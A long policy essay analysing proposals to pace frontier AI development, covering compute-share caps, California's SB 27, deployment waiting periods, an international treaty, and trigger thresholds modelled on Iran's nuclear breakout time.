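In November 2026, many people in Washington and San Francisco were discussing whether to "pace" AI, meaning to control how fast it advances. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would involve. That week the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, published a fairly concrete proposal for how to do it.

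*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In its example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 2% to serve customers whose conversations it then trains on. The plan cuts this combined 66% to 20%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse monitoring and for other research, including safety, each rise from 4% to 11%.

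Companies would log what their chips were doing, classify the work and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define.

They roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the point at which AI research begins to accelerate explosively. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company cuts its research share from s₀ to s₁ while its total compute grows by a factor b each year, its research compute returns to the old level after:

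time in years = log(s₀/s₁) / log b

| Growth in company's total compute | Cut from 66% to 20% | Cut from 66% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6× a year | 15 months | 19 months |
| 4× a year | 10 months | 13 months |

From then on, research compute reaches every later level with the same delay. Capabilities could be delayed less than compute, because companies would keep the methods they had already developed. Capabilities could also be delayed more, if slower research meant that researchers had less help from better AI.

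A percentage cap cuts research compute once, but it doesn't lengthen the doubling time after that or set a fixed maximum. A company could increase its research allowance by buying more chips for its customers.

The 15% figure happens to be close to one-eighth, and the remaining 85% is a little like the wilderness Elvis and Milligan propose to preserve. But mining the other seven-eighths of the asteroid belt would take decades, whereas a company could probably move much of its compute from customers to research within days, so the reserve gives very little leeway if the rule fails.

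Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

### California's SB 27

California may turn a similar idea into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

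From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The percentage is still blank. A developer is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. These details come from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but openly discuss its weaknesses.

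Like the AI Futures plan, SB 27 caps the share of a company's compute that can go to research. But the bill lets the state's emergency services office change the cap every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That could turn a one-off delay into a lasting limit. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, the office could hold its research compute constant by cutting the percentage by 29% each quarter. A cap that started at 15% would be below 4% after a year.

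The bill also sets a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours both measures, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period matters more in the long run.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that both rules exempt models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies might do their research with smaller models, which become more useful every year as methods improve. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a new model just under the threshold would match one trained with almost 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

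They also fear the bill comes too late. For an AI researcher better than any human, one of the group has a median date of May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and the others expect it later in 2027. They think the bill could gain about a year, but call that quite optimistic.

Congress could block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it.

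### Evasion and enforcement

Developers could evade MIRI's treaty by training on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They concede finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Clusters that small are not a worry today, but methods for training one model across many sites could change that. The danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, so finding 99% of them might not be enough.

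A cap on a share is easier to evade with paperwork. A company could describe capabilities work as safety work, or have it done on another firm's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research needs audited accounts of compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In a longer web version of the AI Futures plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows.

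SB 27 is weaker on this point. It requires monthly reports, but independent checks start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. A company whose compute grew fourfold a year would double it three times in that period, which is all the leeway the one-eighth principle allows, before anyone outside verified its figures. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of global revenue if that is more, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

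A country that openly broke MIRI's treaty would be a bigger problem than one that cheated in secret, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place. With 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed, the country would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and match Grok 4's training run in less than five months. Other governments would have only those months to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend the time to perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on deterrence, starting with sanctions and allowing military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

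They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, but argue that leaders who understood the risk would find it. Barnett likewise expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies to enforce the rules on others. That may be true of the first governments to sign, but it is less convincing for a government that joined under pressure. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

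### Lost benefits

A cap would delay the benefits of better models, including those in medicine and science. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and could exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Scher and colleagues accept the remaining delay because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower could reasonably reject the cap.

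The AI Futures plan would give customers more compute at first, but they would wait longer for better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines this trade-off with an economic model in which extra safety research can take compute from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capabilities research delays advances for customers but gives safety researchers more time before each one.

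In the model's main scenario, if AI development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety research early on would cut this to 51%, which is still high. If the initial chance were 25%, it would fall to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research. This suggests that giving safety research more compute may matter more than slowing capabilities research. But the result depends on safety research turning compute into protection fairly reliably, and MIRI argues for a long halt because it doubts this.

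### Rivals who don't join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore has to cover the whole world. To encourage countries to join, it would let only members buy AI chips.

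Supporters of domestic caps think a country can start alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that having about nine times as much AI compute as China gives the US a bigger advantage than being a few months ahead in research.

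A 15% cap would remove much of that advantage. If American companies cut their research share from 66% to 15% and Chinese companies kept theirs at 66%, the American lead in research compute would fall from nine to one to about two to one. China could then catch up by doubling its compute relative to America's. It might need less if it pooled its chips while American companies kept competing with one another, a possibility Parrack also considers.

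## Triggers set by the time a response needs

A trigger at one-eighth leaves three doublings, however short they are. Regulators could instead decide how much time they need and work backwards to the trigger. Negotiators did this in the nuclear agreement that Iran and six world powers reached in 2015.

### Keeping Iran a year from a bomb

The negotiators' main measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the talks it was two to three months, and the United States wanted a year. Albright (2014) told a Senate committee that a one-year breakout time would require Iran to reduce both its uranium stocks and its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

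Under the final terms, as described in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, Iran could keep 6,104 first-generation centrifuges, about a third of what it had, and for ten years could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, whereas bombs use about 90%.

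A rough calculation shows how these limits add up to a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, and starting with the permitted stockpile saves about 900. If each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year:

breakout time ≈ (5,400 − 900) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

Limiting the centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because raising uranium from its natural 0.7% to 3.67% takes nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work. With about four times the permitted stockpile, Iran could have started entirely from low-enriched uranium, and the same centrifuges would have needed less than four months.

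President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed on 1 July 2019 that Iran had exceeded the 300 kg limit, and by November 2021 its stock was about 11 times the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits*. Breakout time had fallen back to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives an official estimate of as little as one week by March 2022.

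Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began striking the country again in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. They have also never seen a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had kept to the agreement, because the limits on centrifuges were temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the thirteenth year. Iran also learned from running better centrifuges after 2019, and American officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the original limits would no longer have restored a full year of breakout time. Better methods similarly make a fixed cap on AI compute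 less effective.

The one-year figure also measured only part of the danger. It applied only if Iran used its declared plants, although American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, which could be several months or longer.

### A breakout time for AI

A September 2026 proposal for pausing frontier AI borrowed the idea. It would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous AI, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or one that helps people carry out biological attacks. The author thinks slow institutions need at least one year to react, and asks for two or three because nobody can estimate this "breakout time" precisely. If the estimate is three years and the true time is one year, governments would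 still have the minimum time they need.

Today's models help researchers build their successors, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half faster. The author therefore expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI to go faster than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way there might be harmless in itself but still leave a rogue developer so close to the limit that nobody would notice in time.

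The author guesses that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, so the leading models are already too advanced for the target. The author suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, restricting access to chips, and lowering the permitted level again if someone leaks a more efficient method. Deletion can't gain much time, because models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind and can't be recalled. On the author's figures, a team starting from one of those models would need 18 to 32 months at today's pace. The low end falls short of even the two-year target, so limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

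Those limits may be easier to enforce than controls on centrifuge parts, which several countries make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. But this doesn't give governments control over chips already sold.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Under his proposal, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This approach doesn't require an estimate of how far away the danger is, because a new wait begins with each new model.

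Someone still has to decide when the wait starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a similar scheme earlier that month, in which companies would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait would run from that date and last 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, since a ban on that would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

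Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Replies came within days, and several included calculations of how much time the plan would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, even assuming no progress during each wait. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

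Research wouldn't stop during a wait, though. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with a model that is only slightly behind. If progress held steady at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the older model would have roughly 92% of the newest one's time horizon after 14 days, 68% after 60 days and 57% after 90 days.

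Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the 60-to-90-day version would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At METR's rate, those models would have about 18% of the newest model's time horizon.

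Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers this kind of argument by saying that safe development is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks repeated his complaint about the burden on smaller firms and called the wider plan "regulatory capture". These objections are stronger against the compulsory tests and audits in Amodei's plan than against the waiting period, which would apply only to companies pushing the frontier forward.

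### How long real responses take

Political institutions have a more mixed record on speed than Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added duties that began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal.

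California was much quicker. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect the following January. But in February 2024 Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost two years to get a weaker law. SB 53 also lets companies write their own safety frameworks, so the state had few detailed rules to draft before the law could take effect.

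Federal law would probably take longer. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated four to six years from start to enforceable rule, including one to two years of rulemaking after Congress acts. Congress can act faster after a crisis. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounts, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. The president signed the Dodd-Frank Act, on banking, in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, though the commenter gave 15 months.

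Voluntary action is far faster. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and on 29 September the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. However, VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's call there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

Some responses would also require construction. For example, MIRI's draft treaty would move most AI chips into monitored facilities. If governments had to build new facilities, construction might take about as long as it does for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 years.

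### Working backwards to the trigger

For a response that takes time L and a quantity that doubles every T, the rearranged leeway formula puts the trigger at:

f = 2^(−L/T)

The table applies this to the space economy and to several responses for AI. For AI, it uses doubling times of 5.2 months for training compute and 3.6 months for METR's time horizon.

| Response | Time needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Trigger as a share of the limit |
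|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a space economy | 60 years | 20 years | 3 | 1/8 |
| A law like SB 53 | 1 year | 5.2 months | 2.3 | 1/5 |
| A law like SB 53 | 1 year | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 1/10 |
| A gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | 5.2 months | 4.8 | 1/29 |
| A gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | 3.6 months | 7 | 1/130 |
| The longer AI breakout time | 3 years | 5.2 months | 6.9 | 1/120 |
| The longer AI breakout time | 3 years | 3.6 months | 10 | 1/1,000 |
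| A law like the EU AI Act | 5.3 years | 5.2 months | 12.3 | 1/5,000 |
| A law like the EU AI Act | 5.3 years | 3.6 months | 17.8 | 1/220,000 |

The trigger depends only on the ratio of L to T. Three years is a twentieth of the time that Elvis and Milligan allow for a response, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 67 times as fast as their space economy.

A trigger at a thousandth of the limit would come very early. If the limit were a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours), the trigger would be a horizon of ten minutes, measured by how long the task takes a person. Models passed that level in 2024, when few people would have accepted it as a reason to restrict AI. On METR's trend, they would reach 167 hours around September 2027, a little over three years later.

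Acceleration would push the trigger lower still. If the doubling time were 3.6 months at the trigger and each doubling then took 93% as long as the last, close to METR's record so far, three years would contain 16.6 doublings, and the trigger would have to be at about 1/100,000. If the figure were 90%, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 36 months in total, so no trigger, however low, could give the full three years.

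### The cost of a very early trigger

Elvis and Milligan rejected triggers of 1/16 and 1/32 because they are sensitive to errors in the growth rate, and a trigger of 1/1,000 is much more sensitive. METR's estimates of the doubling time, excluding the one for the trend since 2019, range from 89 to 131 days. At those rates, the roughly ten doublings left at 1/1,000 would take 29 to 43 months, while the three left at 1/8 would take 9 to 13 months.

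An early trigger is safer if regulators overestimate the limit. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a tenth of the level they expected. A trigger at one-eighth of the expected level would then be above the true limit, so the model would become dangerous before reaching the trigger. A trigger at 1/1,000 would still leave 6.7 doublings, or about two years at METR's rate. Since nobody knows where the limit for AI is, this margin for error seems more important than the exact date.

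An early trigger does the most harm when the response is drastic. Halting AI development at a thousandth of the dangerous level would mean giving up years of useful progress, possibly because someone had set the limit far too low. Writing a law or hiring inspectors at that level would do little harm, even if it later proved unnecessary.

### Faster responses, slower growth or several triggers

Governments could respond faster by preparing in advance. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could order a temporary pause with little setup, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. An agency that already had the legal authority to do this might act within weeks, much as IANA distributed its last five blocks in a single step. But passing a law to grant that authority could take years, so legislators would have to start well before the trigger.

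Slower growth would allow a later trigger. For one-eighth to provide three years, training compute could only double each year instead of growing fivefold. To provide the 64 months that the EU needed, growth would have to fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Amodei's waiting period would help much less. A delay of 126 days, Gould and Bostock's figure for a 60-day wait, equals about 1.15 doublings at METR's rate, which would move a trigger from 1/1,000 to roughly 1/460. Slowing growth by law would also take time to arrange, although SB 27 would start less than four months after its introduction.

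A series of triggers would match the burden of each response to the strength of the evidence. Given the 3.6-month doubling time, legislators could start drafting at 1/1,000, governments could start building monitored facilities at 1/130, and legislators could start passing a transparency law at 1/10. Regulators could also use the early triggers to measure the growth rate. If the quantity took 18 months to grow from 1/1,000 to 1/130 instead of the expected 11, they could raise the later triggers accordingly.

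According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour a version of this, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest measures and add more demanding ones as governments learn to carry them out.

A sequence seems the most practical of these options, since it requires little while the danger is distant and doesn't depend on one forecast. But it works only if companies and governments take the later, more demanding steps, which they have the most reason to postpone. Iran exceeded the limits on its nuclear program one after another for years, mostly in view of inspectors. When the bombing began in June 2025, American intelligence estimated that its breakout time was probably less than a week.
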